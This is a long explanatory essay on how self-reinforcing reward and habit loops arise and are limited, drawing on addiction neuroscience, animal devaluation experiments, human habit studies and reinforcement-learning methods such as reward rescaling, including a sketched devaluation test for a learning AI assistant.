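The fall from 8 to 2 is tolerance, and the fall from −2 to −8 is withdrawal. In *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*, Solomon (1980) argued that such changes create new motives. Here, the first dose improved the user's mood by 8 points. The later one improves it by 10, from −8 to 2, although the high has shrunk by three quarters. A learner rewarded for improvement, like Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic agent, would learn more from the later dose than from the first, so the loop would strengthen as tolerance grows.

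The theory doesn't fit every pleasure. Exercise, for instance, can lift people's mood during and after the activity, with no opposing reaction. Where the theory does apply, there is reason for hope, because someone who stops the behavior for long enough should lose the opposing reaction and return to the old baseline.

### When the baseline moves

*Drug Abuse* (Koob and Le Moal) describes addiction as a spiral in which the brain's reward systems become increasingly disturbed until the user loses control over taking the drug. *Neurobiological mechanisms in the transition from drug use to drug dependence* (Koob, Ahmed and colleagues, 2003) describes the changes as allostatic, meaning the body settles around a new level instead of returning to the old one. For example, if each binge lowers someone's mood by 4 points and they recover only 3 before the next, they start each binge a point lower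 than the last.

Serge Ahmed and George Koob tested this idea in 1998 with rats that could give themselves cocaine for either one hour or six hours a day. According to Oxford University Press' *Animal Models of Compulsive Cocaine Use*, the six-hour rats began to take more within a few sessions, and their intake kept rising through all 12. In a later experiment, such rats took more than the one-hour rats even in the first hour of a session, when both groups had had the same time with the drug.

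The later experiment also measured the weakest electrical brain stimulation that the rats would work for. This threshold rose in the long-access rats as they took more cocaine. It did not change in the one-hour rats and was similar to that of rats that had never had cocaine.

Cocaine intake still has limits. According to *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation* (1999), rats with restricted access tend to keep their intake at a certain level over time and across doses, as if they were holding the drug's effect near a target. This negative feedback continues after long access, but the target rises and stays higher, so the feedback allows more and more of the drug.

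Koob proposes that the rats took more cocaine to make up for a reward system that had become less sensitive. The threshold results fit this, but the extra cocaine may itself have caused the loss of sensitivity. The results also don't show whether the rats found cocaine less pleasant, because the threshold measures how hard a rat will work for electrical current, and a rat could lose interest in the current while wanting the drug more.

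### Less pleasure, more wanting

*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* points out that habituation theory and the law of effect make opposite predictions about a repeated reward. Habituation theory predicts that an animal will respond less and less to anything repeated. In animal research, though, more frequent reinforcement has consistently produced more responding.

To explain how pursuit of a reward can grow while the pleasure fades, the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish liking, the pleasure of getting something, from wanting, the pull towards it. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as human babies do, and Berridge and Robinson used such reactions to measure liking. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain areas no longer sought food or ate without help, but they still licked their lips when sugar was placed in their mouths.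 Mice with unusually high dopamine pursued a sweet reward more eagerly but did not seem to like it any better.

Berridge and Robinson argue that repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system more sensitive, especially to cues for the drug, while liking stays the same or declines. If so, hedonic adaptation can't stop the loop, because the loop doesn't depend on pleasure. The rats with long access would have taken more cocaine because they had come to want it more. Koob and Le Moal's account allows for this, since they suspect that both increased sensitivity and adaptation contribute.

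Prosperity may have a milder effect of the same kind. Lindqvist and colleagues cite a large literature arguing that people raise their aspirations when their finances improve. Someone who has got used to a promotion may enjoy it less and therefore start working towards the next one. Adaptation then makes the present job less satisfying without weakening ambition, and work can go on crowding out everything else.

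### Why an agent might benefit from dissatisfaction

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why evolution would have left people so hard to satisfy. They simulated agents that learned a value for each action in each situation from a mixture of three signals. The signals were the reward itself; the reward minus the value already learned for the action, which represented habituation; and the reward minus an aspiration level, which represented comparison. They tried 1,330 mixtures and judged each by how much actual reward the agent collected.

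In the simplest environment, the agent had to find food on a grid of 49 squares with walls, poison and traps. It could then stay on the food square and earn 1 at every step. Over 2,500 steps, agents that learned from food alone earned an average of 1,322, while agents that learned only from comparison earned 2,097. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 gets −0.95 on every empty square, so it lowers its estimate of each square it visits and moves on to ones it hasn't tried. An agent that learns from food alone has no reason to prefer new squares, so it wanders until it finds the food by chance.

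Habituation helped when the food moved every 1,250 steps. Agents that learned from food alone earned 840 over 5,000 steps, those that learned from comparison earned 2,669, and those that combined comparison with habituation earned 2,846. The difference came from how highly each agent had come to value the old location. With γ at 0.99, earning 1 at every step gives a value of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Subtracting an aspiration level of 0.95 leaves 0.05 per step, which gives a value of 5. Adding habituation lowers the value to 1.04.

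Suppose the food then disappears and the agent, which has a learning rate of 0.1, stays where it is. An untried place has a value of 0, so the old location's value has to fall below 0 before the new place looks better.

| What the agent learns from | Value of staying with the food | Empty steps before the value falls below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Food alone | 100 | It never does |
| Comparison | 5 | 52 |
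| Comparison and habituation | 1.04 | 7 |

Adaptation therefore limits how long an agent persists after the reward has gone, but it doesn't make the agent leave while it is still being fed. As long as the food is there, staying is worth 1.04 and leaving is worth less, even though the agent's habituated reward has dropped almost to zero.

In a task with no end, subtracting a fixed aspiration level ρ from every reward lowers every long-run value by ρ / (1 − γ) and leaves their order unchanged. An ordinary agent whose values all started at ρ / (1 − γ), which is 95 in this example, would make the same choices as the comparing agent. So comparison with a fixed level can be reduced to optimistic starting values, although Dubey and colleagues say that comparison can't be. It affects which actions the agent tries and how soon, but not which action is best.

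The benefits also depended on setting the level well. On a larger grid of 169 squares, where reaching the food sent the agent to a random square, agents that learned only from comparison earned 103 and those that also habituated earned 130. In a simpler version, the food always sent the agent back to the start. The agent that learned only from comparison lowered the value it gave the starting squares so often that it began to avoid the food. One such agent took three steps to reach food one step away. Habituation prevented this, because an agent that expects something bad and gets nothing registers the outcome as a gain.

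Dubey and colleagues then gave agents a repeated choice among ten options. When the options gave almost the same reward, comparing rewards with an aspiration level brought the agents no extra reward, and they fell short of their aspirations throughout. When the rewards drifted over time, the best agent had an aspiration level that rose by 0.005 at every step. It collected 34,609 in reward, against 32,220 for an ordinary agent and 30,880 for one with a fixed aspiration level. The rewards it collected grew, but the signal it learned from kept falling because its aspirations rose faster.

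Dubey and colleagues treat that signal as a rough stand-in for happiness, and they acknowledge that this blurs the difference between liking and wanting. Their ordinary agents also explored poorly, which made comparison look good. When the options were stable and clearly different, a standard algorithm that favors options whose value is still uncertain earned more than any of the comparing agents. The simulations show that dissatisfaction can make up for weak exploration, but engineers have other ways to make an agent explore.

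### Rescaled rewards in machine learning

Engineers rescale rewards mainly to keep training stable. A neural network tuned for errors of about 1 can learn badly when errors suddenly reach 1,000. DeepMind's early Atari-playing agents avoided this by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1, so a large reward counted no more than a small one. Pop-Art, which Hado van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016, rescales the values the network has to learn, using running estimates of their average and spread. Whenever those estimates change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that predictions in the original units stay the same. The standard form of GRPO also rescales, subtracting the average of each group's scores and then dividing by their standard deviation.

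This is a true counterpart of what Tobler found in dopamine neurons, because in both cases the spread of the rewards determines how strongly a given surprise affects learning. GRPO is the closer match of the two methods, because it rescales separately for each question, as the neurons did for each picture. Neither resembles an opponent process or a drug user's shifting baseline, since nothing in either method grows worse with repetition.

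The two-action learner shows how rescaling affects a loop. Suppose action A gives a reward of 2 and action B a reward of 1, and the learner subtracts its average reward from each reward before updating. The table shows the average change in θ, the number that sets the probability of A, for a step size of 1.

| Probability of A | Rewards of 2 and 1 | Rewards of 200 and 100 | Either pair, divided by the standard deviation |
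|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |

Without rescaling, multiplying the rewards by 100 makes the updates 100 times as large. Rescaling makes the updates identical for both pairs of rewards. But every number in the table is positive, so A becomes more likely in every case. Rescaling never makes the learner prefer A less, however often it has chosen A.

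With rewards of 2 and 1, the rescaled update at 99 percent is ten times as large as the plain one. The learner almost always gets 2 at that point, so its rewards hardly vary, and dividing the errors by the rewards' small standard deviation makes them bigger. Updates normally shrink as a policy comes to favor one action, and rescaling removes part of that slowdown.

Rescaling can keep one task from crowding out others. If one network learns several games at once, a game that awards thousands of points can dominate its training, leaving little influence for a game that awards single points. In 2018, Matteo Hessel and colleagues used Pop-Art to give 57 Atari games a more equal influence on a single agent. Within each game, though, the agent still learned to prefer whatever scored best.

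Rescaling can even help a behavior with a trivial advantage take over. If half the answers in a group score 0.80 and the other half 0.81, GRPO turns the scores into −1 and +1, just as it would if they were 0 and 1. If a recommendation system learned this way from viewing time, it could strengthen a recommendation that people watched for an extra second as quickly as one they watched for an extra hour.

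## Habits and the return of control to goals

Hedonic adaptation can make a reward less pleasant without making people pursue it any less. One possible reason is that a well-practiced action may stop depending on its outcome. Psychologists distinguish between a goal-directed action, which an animal chooses because it expects an outcome and currently wants it, and a habit, which a situation triggers whether or not the animal still wants the outcome. Going to the tap because you are thirsty is goal-directed, while flicking the light switch during a power cut is a habit.

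Whether an action is habitual or goal-directed affects what can stop a self-reinforcing loop. Satiety lowers the value of an outcome, so it can weaken only actions that depend on that value. An animal with a strong habit may keep working for food when it is full, until something returns control to its goals.

### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then gave some of the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the others a similar aversion to the second food. When the rats could press the lever again but received no food, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

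This is the outcome devaluation test. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) explain that the food was sucrose pellets and that the rats developed the aversion because lithium chloride injections made them ill after eating.

The test works only if pressing the lever delivers no food. Suppose a rat has stored a value of 1 for pressing, and illness has changed the worth of a pellet from 1 to −1. If pressing still brought pellets, the first would produce an error of −2, and the rat would soon learn to stop even if it had not known what pressing would bring. Without pellets, it can avoid the lever only by combining two facts it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

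Rats do not always change their behavior at once when a reward becomes unpleasant. Balleine and colleagues taught thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for sugar water, or the reverse, and afterwards made them ill once. When tested, the rats cut back on the second action but not the first. They did less of the first only if they had tasted the sugar water again after the illness and found that they now disliked it. An animal can therefore keep performing an action because it has not yet registered that the outcome is bad, rather than because the action is a habit.

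*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) summarizes experiments in which moderately trained rats pressed less for devalued food, while extensively trained rats pressed about as much as before. But rats that had learned two actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation despite long training. Weaker evidence suggests that putting the head into the food tray, which comes right before the reward, also stays sensitive.

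The amount of practice alone also doesn't reliably predict whether a behavior has become a habit. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial, which gave rats a clear cue to press, and within a few sessions their pressing had become insensitive to a drop in the reward's value. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that even after at least 100 sessions, rats still pressed less for alcohol if they had just drunk some, though individual rats varied.

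### Switching a habit off

Brain damage can block either kind of control, and the remaining kind can evidently still produce the behavior. Daw and colleagues describe rats that had lost the dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum. These rats learned to press almost normally, but remained sensitive to devaluation however long they trained. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, an area at the front of the brain, made even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation.

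The most informative experiments involve the infralimbic cortex, just below the prelimbic cortex. According to *Optogenetic dissection of medial prefrontal cortex circuitry*, Coutureau and Killcross showed in 2003 that inactivating this area made rats' fixed responses flexible again. In 2012 Kyle Smith and colleagues repeated the finding with much finer timing. They overtrained rats to run a T-shaped maze, where a cue indicated which way to turn for a reward, and then devalued the reward at one end. *Investigating habits* reports that normal overtrained rats kept running to both ends. In other rats, the researchers used light to suppress infralimbic cells only while the rats were running. These rats made about half as many runs to the devalued end when the cue sent them there, much like rats without the extra training.

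Suppressing a few cells during a run gives a rat no new information about the food, so the rats must still have known which food was at each end, even though this knowledge had stopped affecting where they ran. Overtraining had therefore overridden goal-directed control without erasing it.

Habits can survive in the same way when they no longer control behavior. After the infralimbic cortex was suppressed, Smith's rats developed a new pattern of running. When the researchers later suppressed it again, the rats lost the new pattern and returned to the original habit. The infralimbic cortex may therefore favor whichever pattern the animal has adopted most recently. If it simply stored habits, suppressing it should not have revived one.

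In *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior's Status*, a University of Vermont dissertation, rats had a response that was goal-directed in one place and habitual in another. Inactivating the infralimbic cortex could turn the goal-directed action into a habit. But when Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018), in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, suppressed the area in mice only at the moment of a habitual press, the mice again noticed changes in what pressing earned. The area clearly helps determine whether an animal's behavior is habitual or goal-directed, but it isn't a simple switch between the two.

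### What decides which system is in control

Daw and colleagues explained the two systems as two methods from reinforcement learning. The habit system stores a single value, called a cached value, for each action in each situation. The goal-directed system stores what each action leads to and calculates values when it needs them by searching through the possible next steps. Suppose pressing the lever drops food into a tray, and eating it is worth 1. Both systems value the press at 1. If the food becomes worthless, the goal-directed system calculates a new value of 0 for the press, but the habit system still uses the cached value of 1.

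Searching uses experience efficiently, because one new fact about an outcome immediately changes the value of every action that leads to that outcome. But each further step of a search adds errors, which a cached value avoids because it needs no search. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain uses whichever system gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value.

Suppose the search has an uncertainty of 0.02 plus 0.01 for every step to the food, while the cache's uncertainty starts at 0.10 and falls to 0.035 after long practice. At first the search has the lower uncertainty for both actions, so it controls both. After long practice it still controls entering the tray, which is one step from the food, because its uncertainty there is only 0.03. The cache takes over pressing the lever, which is two steps away, because the search's uncertainty there is 0.04. Pressing the lever therefore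 becomes a habit but entering the tray does not, as in the rats. With two levers and two foods, the animal has less experience of each, so the cache stays more uncertain and the search keeps control. Simulations by Daw and colleagues reproduced all of these results. Daw and colleagues also assumed that the world can change at any time, because otherwise the cache's uncertainty would eventually vanish.

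In 2014 Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty suggested that the brain tracks each system's reliability by how far off its recent predictions were. If a familiar action starts to bring surprising results, the habit system becomes less reliable and control can return to planning. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* considers a different factor, the time that planning takes.

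All three theories assume that a habit depends on a stored value, but Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig argued in 2019 that it doesn't. In their account, each action has a habit strength between 0 and 1 in each situation. Whenever the animal acts, the strength of the action it took moves a fraction of the way towards 1, and the strengths of the others move the same fraction of the way towards 0. Reward affects a habit only by affecting which actions the animal repeats.

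### Dopamine for unexpected actions

A habit of this kind needs a teaching signal that reflects how unexpected an action was. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) found one in mice. The mice heard a burst of tones and had to go left or right for a reward, depending on whether most were high or low. In the lower front part of the striatum, dopamine followed the reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and it did not respond to whether the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

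The dopamine signal in the tail shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in how they moved did not account for the decline. The signal was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound on the previous trial. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced more dopamine again. An action prediction error, which is the action taken minus how strongly the situation predicted it, would be expected to change in these ways.

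Greenstreet and colleagues then used light to release extra dopamine in the tail as a mouse made its choice. Over a session, the mice increasingly favored that choice, because the dopamine strengthened the link between a sound and a movement. The stimulation did not have this effect when it came at the moment of reward or when the mice could choose freely. The mice also did not seek out places where they received it, so it did not seem pleasant.

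In a computer model, a learner with only this signal never mastered the task, because it repeated its own random choices. A learner with only reward prediction errors did master it, and one with both signals learned fastest. When the researchers also let the reward-based action preferences fade once rewards became predictable, the repetition system took over control of the model's choices. Similarly, silencing cells in the tail made no significant difference to the mice's choices early in training, but affected them consistently once the mice got more than about 65 percent of trials right.

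Greenstreet and colleagues did not report an outcome devaluation test in these mice, so the link between the signal and insensitivity to outcomes still rests mainly on theory.

### A loop that needs no reward

Learning from repetition reinforces itself: repeating an action makes it more likely to be repeated, whether or not it is rewarded. The two-action learner from the beginning of this account is an example. Both of its actions always gave a reward of 1, so the reward carried no information, and its updates of 1 − *p* after A and −*p* after B were action prediction errors.

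Suppose a learner follows Miller's rule with two actions and chooses each with a probability equal to its habit strength. As in the two-action learner, chance pushes the strengths apart until one action dominates. The speed depends on the fraction by which each choice moves the strengths. The product of the two strengths measures how mixed the behavior is, from 0.25 at 50:50 down to 0. Its average halves about every 69 choices when the fraction is 0.1, and about every 6,900 when it is 0.01. A slow enough learner could therefore show no clear preference for a whole experiment, which may be why the repetition-only model kept choosing left and right equally often.

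Expectation of reward can't limit this loop, because the update doesn't use reward. So even after a reward-based loop stops growing because the reward is fully expected, repetition can still strengthen the steady behavior it leaves behind.

The loop slows down because the error shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the action, and a fully predicted action produces no error. If each repetition adds 0.1 of the error to the action's strength, repeating an action with a strength of 0.5 adds 0.05, while repeating one with a strength of 0.9 adds only 0.01. As with expected rewards, the shrinking error limits how strong the habit can get but doesn't weaken it.

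A habit weakens only when something else is done in the same situation. If the goal-directed system selects the other action, a habit strength of 0.9 falls to 0.81, then to 0.73, and is below 0.5 after six such choices. Avoiding the situation would leave the habit as strong as before. The memories can also last without reward. Greenstreet and colleagues cite work on the corresponding brain region in primates, where unrewarded learned responses survived for more than 100 days.

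### Five failures in people

Habits have been surprisingly hard to produce in people in the laboratory, which suggests that practice alone may not be enough to build them. In 2009, however, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, for either one day or three. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing.

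de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce such an effect and failed each time. In the first experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a mild shock to the left or right wrist. Some practiced twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percent on average, against 2 percent for the other, and the longer training made no reliable difference to this gap. A second experiment used unpleasant noises and up to 96 repetitions per signal. The people who had practiced most were, if anything, more flexible than those with half as much practice.

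The third experiment put participants under time pressure. They earned points by pressing keys in response to symbols. After seeing the symbols either 32 or 160 times, they had to hold back when a symbol led to a coin that had lost its value. The last two experiments repeated Tricomi's snack task. None of these experiments showed that overtraining produced stronger habits.

Eva Pool and colleagues, and later Rani Gera and colleagues, also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result, but they drew a different conclusion. Most of their participants did not press less for a snack they had just filled up on, whether their training had been short or long. Both groups took this to mean that the task creates habits within a day, which would leave nothing for further training to add.

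Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected a simpler cause, which was that people who are full may still want to earn a snack for later. Pressing for it can then be goal-directed. They replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost money. Among 107 students, training for three days instead of one again made no difference, but now most participants responded to the devaluation. Those who kept pressing had often misunderstood the instructions. A reanalysis of the two earlier data sets also found more habit-like pressing where the devaluation had been less effective. This analysis was unplanned, but it fits the money experiment well and casts doubt on whether the pressing seen after one day of training was habitual.

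Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, examined another version of the test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, but it did not detect habits either.

Some experiments have induced habits in people. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite work in which people gave habitual responses when they had to answer very fast and correct ones when they had more time. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a game on participants' phones, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who had received the most training and reward, were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* obtained inflexible responses within a session of about an hour, though around half the participants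 in the first version of the task had to be excluded.

The fast-response results suggest that people form habits in these tasks, but that planning usually corrects them before they affect behavior. If so, the experiments measured how well participants could override their habits more than how strong those habits were. De Wit and colleagues similarly argue in the context of psychiatric research that people with compulsions, including some dependent on drugs, may fail devaluation tests because their goal-directed control is weak rather than because their habits are strong.

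### Caches and planners in machines

Daw's theory came from reinforcement learning, so each of its two systems is also a type of algorithm. A model-free agent stores values or a policy, and a model-based agent plans. In both rats and programs, devaluing an outcome doesn't by itself change a cached value, because the value contains no record of which outcome it came from.

Some programs combine habit and planning. The game-playing system AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests promising moves and a search that looks ahead from them. The network is trained to suggest the moves that the search favored, which resembles practice turning planned actions into habits. However, AlphaZero searches before every move in a game, so it does not choose between habit and planning. It would also be less flexible than it seems if its goal changed, because the search scores the furthest positions it reaches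 with a second cached estimate, learned under the old goal. The simulated agent in *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) is closer to the brain theories. It has a goal-directed mode and a habitual mode, which learned over 400,000 steps to take short routes to either of two exits.

Habits that form through repetition, regardless of value, also have a close counterpart in AI. If an AI system trains on unfiltered records of its own behavior to predict what it did, the update for each action it took is proportional to one minus the probability it had given that action. This difference is an action prediction error, and training on it strengthens whatever the system does. A continual learner trained this way could narrow its behavior without any reward, whereas the loss of variety in language models during reinforcement learning starts from rewards.

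An agent can also pass the devaluation test without planning. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses the successor representation, which stores how often each action will eventually lead to each situation, but not the steps between them. Multiplying these figures by each situation's current worth gives the action's value. Suppose pressing a lever turns on a light, and the light leads to food. Later, the agent starts from the light several times, without pressing the lever, and finds that the light now leads to an empty tray.

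| What the agent stores | The food becomes unwanted | The light stops leading to food |
|---|---|---|
| One value per action | Keeps pressing | Keeps pressing |
| How often each action ends in each situation | Stops | Keeps pressing |
| What each step leads to | Stops | Stops |

Millidge's agent with separate accounts for food and water would behave like the agent in the middle row. Distinguishing it from a planner requires both changes.

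### Testing an AI agent for habits

Suppose an AI office assistant keeps learning from its users' approval. Every Friday a sales file arrives, and the assistant makes a chart for one manager and a written summary for another. Testers save one copy of the assistant after 20 approvals of each kind of document and another after 2,000.

Next, they devalue one outcome by telling both copies, in a separate conversation that the assistant will remember, that the manager who used the chart has left and nobody else wants it. They must not tell the copies to stop making charts, because the copies could then comply without connecting the chart to its purpose. To balance the test, they tell further copies that nobody needs the summary. Then they ask each copy who uses each document. As the human experiments showed, continuing to produce an unwanted document is weak evidence of habit if the copy never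 learned that the document was unwanted.

The testers then send the usual Friday file, with approval switched off and the weights and stored memory frozen. This replaces the lever that delivers nothing. They run the test many times and count how often each copy makes the unwanted document and the wanted one. If the copy with 20 approvals drops the chart but the copy with 2,000 still makes it, although both know that nobody wants it, practice has produced a habit. The testers should also compare runs in which the assistant must act at once with runs in which it can reason first, since hurry brought out habits in people. They can then turn learning and feedback back on and count how many unwanted charts each copy makes before it stops.

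Researchers have run devaluation tests on simulated agents. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off*, an agent learns to press a lever and enter a food tray for a reward of 1. Before the final test, the food becomes poisonous and its reward drops to −1. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a released AI agent. In BioBlue, language models kept consuming after their rewards turned negative, but this was not a devaluation test because they saw the reward at every step and had no earlier training on the action. It is therefore unknown whether long practice makes any AI product that learns from its users less sensitive to what they currently want.

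## Why most drug users do not become addicted

Most people who try alcohol, cocaine or cannabis never become addicted to it, and most of those who do become addicted eventually stop. This is surprising because drugs should produce the self-reinforcing loops that are hardest to stop. Many drugs raise dopamine directly, people don't get full from them as they do from food, and regular users get a great deal of practice.

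### How many become dependent, and how many stop

*Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero et al., 2011) uses interviews with a large sample of American adults to estimate how many users of each drug would ever become dependent, the diagnostic term for addiction at the time. Drug Policy Facts quotes the paper's estimates for the first ten years of use.

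| Drug | Dependent within ten years | Dependent at some point in life | Time by which half of cases had begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% | 27 years |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% | 13 years |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% | 4 years |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% | 5 years |

Nicotine is the exception because smokers go on becoming dependent for decades, although after ten years the share who have become dependent is close to cocaine's. One plausible reason is that people can smoke and still work, drive and look after children, so they face little pressure to stop early. Heroin users become dependent faster than users of any drug in the table. Drug Policy Facts' *Risk of Heroin Dependence After Onset of Use* quotes an estimate that 23 to 38 percent of new users become dependent within about a year.

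Rats also differ in this way. In 2004 Véronique Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues let rats give themselves cocaine for about three months. They measured whether each rat kept trying when a signal showed that no cocaine was available, how hard it would work for a dose, and whether it continued despite a shock. A score counted as high if it was in the top third of the group, so at most a third of the rats could score high on all three measures. About 17 percent did, compared with the roughly 4 percent expected if the scores had been unrelated. The 17 percent is close to the human figure for cocaine, but it depends on where the cutoff was set. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these behaviors occur together in the same rats than that one rat in six becomes addicted.

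Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, used data from a US survey to estimate how long dependence lasts. Half of those who had been dependent on cocaine no longer were after 4 years, compared with 6 years for cannabis and 16 for alcohol. The share of those still dependent who stopped each year was roughly constant, at about 16 percent for cocaine, 11 percent for cannabis and 4 percent for alcohol. Only 16 percent of currently dependent people were in treatment, even counting self-help groups, so Heyman concludes that most people stop without professional help. This doesn't show that treatment is useless, since the people who seek it may have the most severe problems.

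"Stopping" here means not having met the criteria for dependence for at least a year, so it includes people who still use the drug a little. The survey also relied on people's memories and missed those who had died or could not be reached, although Heyman argues that there were too few to change the trends much. A more recent survey by SAMHSA (2025), the US agency for substance abuse and mental health, also suggests that recovery is common. In that survey, 12.2 percent of adults thought they had ever had a problem with alcohol or drugs, and 74.3 percent of these considered themselves recovered or in recovery.

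Some people must be much less likely to stop than others, though. If everyone dependent on cannabis at 20 had the same 11 percent chance of stopping each year, fewer than 2 percent would still be dependent at 55, but Heyman reports that about 8 percent remained heavy users well into their 50s.

### Sugar water, company and cocaine

A rat alone in a box with a cocaine lever has little else to do. In 2007 Magalie Lenoir and colleagues, working with Serge Ahmed in Bordeaux, gave rats a choice between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Ninety-four percent preferred the saccharin. Larger doses of cocaine did not reverse the preference, even in rats whose cocaine intake had escalated. In a later experiment by the same laboratory, which Heyman describes, rats had about an 85 percent chance of switching from cocaine to saccharin, no matter how much cocaine they had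 already taken.

Social contact can compete with drugs too. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a dose of a drug, such as methamphetamine, and time with another rat. The rats overwhelmingly chose company, even those that had scored high on addiction-like behavior. When the researchers delayed the company or punished the rats for choosing it, their preference for company weakened.

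These experiments show that an available alternative can lead animals to pass up a drug, but their design favors the alternative. Sweetness reaches the tongue at once, while an injection takes several seconds to affect the brain, and animals give less weight to delayed rewards. The choices also come minutes apart, so the effects of one dose can wear off before the next choice. Later work from Ahmed's laboratory found that rats chose cocaine more often when still under its influence, probably because cocaine reduces the appetite for sugar. Even if most rats prefer saccharin, the few that prefer cocaine may be the best model of addiction.

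Social contact can reduce drug seeking even after the contact has ended. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, trained male rats to poke their noses into a hole for cocaine, extinguished the habit, and waited four weeks. Some rats then spent 30 minutes with two young rats just before a test with the light and tone that used to accompany the drug. They poked less than rats that had waited alone. Time with toy rats or anesthetized rats did not reduce poking. Social contact also reduced heroin seeking.

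The researchers followed 380 dopamine neurons through both experiences. Of these, 84 responded only to cocaine seeking, 65 only to company, and 34 to both. If the two kinds of response were unrelated, about 31 neurons would respond to both by chance, so the overlap is close to what chance predicts. Zheng and colleagues also found that the groups inhibit each other. Time with other rats may therefore both weaken the dopamine response to drug seeking and leave less time for drugs. The rats were tested right after the visit, so the result doesn't show how long the protection lasts.

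### When cocaine comes with a shock

Punishment can also limit drug use. In *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* (Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues, 2022), 35 mice learned to press a lever for cocaine in 12 daily five-hour sessions. The mice then received a half-second foot shock with every third dose. Twenty-seven cut back sharply and eight carried on. Before the shocks, the two groups had taken similar amounts of cocaine and worked equally hard for it.

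The day after the last shocks, the researchers measured the strength of the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum. They also examined other mice that had taken cocaine but never received shocks, and in all of them the connections onto cells with D1 dopamine receptors, which help start actions, had become stronger. This strengthening was gone in mice that gave up under punishment but remained in mice that persisted, which also had stronger connections onto cells with D2 receptors.

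The D2 result is puzzling because D2 cells belong to a pathway that normally holds actions back. Pascoli and colleagues suggest that shocks caused brief dips in dopamine, which would strengthen connections onto these cells. That could explain how the connections grew stronger, but not why this would help a mouse persist. The loss of strengthening in the other mice might also result from taking less cocaine.

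An earlier experiment by the same Geneva laboratory, published in 2018, gives better evidence of cause and effect. After shocks made some mice stop pressing a lever for dopamine stimulation, the researchers strengthened the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, and the mice began pressing again despite the shocks. When the researchers weakened these connections in mice that had kept pressing, those mice pressed less.

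Persistence might also come from a weak response to the punishment. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that detects threats and helps trigger defensive reactions. Mice poked their noses into a hole to turn on a laser that activated their dopamine neurons, and every third activation brought a shock. In mice that persisted, the superior colliculus responded less to the laser and shock together than in the other mice. The persistent mice were no less sensitive to heat on a hot-plate test of pain, and they did not work harder for the laser.

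Yang and colleagues then used a drug to suppress the superior colliculus in 20 mice, and the number that persisted despite the shocks rose from 6 to 16. When they activated the area in another 24 mice, the number fell from 12 to 7. That fall could be due to chance, although the persistent mice took significantly fewer stimulations. Both experiments compared the same mice before and after the drug, so repeated testing may explain part of the change. Still, the results suggest that punishment can fail because the brain registers the harm too weakly, even if the reward is no greater than usual.

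### Serotonin as a brake

Another possible limit is serotonin, which neurons in the brainstem release across much of the brain. *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (2002) proposed that it opposes dopamine. *Opponent control of reinforcement by striatal dopamine and serotonin* (Cardozo Pinto, Pomrenze and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in mice whose dopamine and serotonin neurons the researchers could control separately. In the nucleus accumbens, a reward raised dopamine and lowered serotonin. Dampening either response alone impaired learning somewhat, while dampening both severely disrupted it. Reproducing both responses together also reinforced behavior more strongly than reproducing either one.

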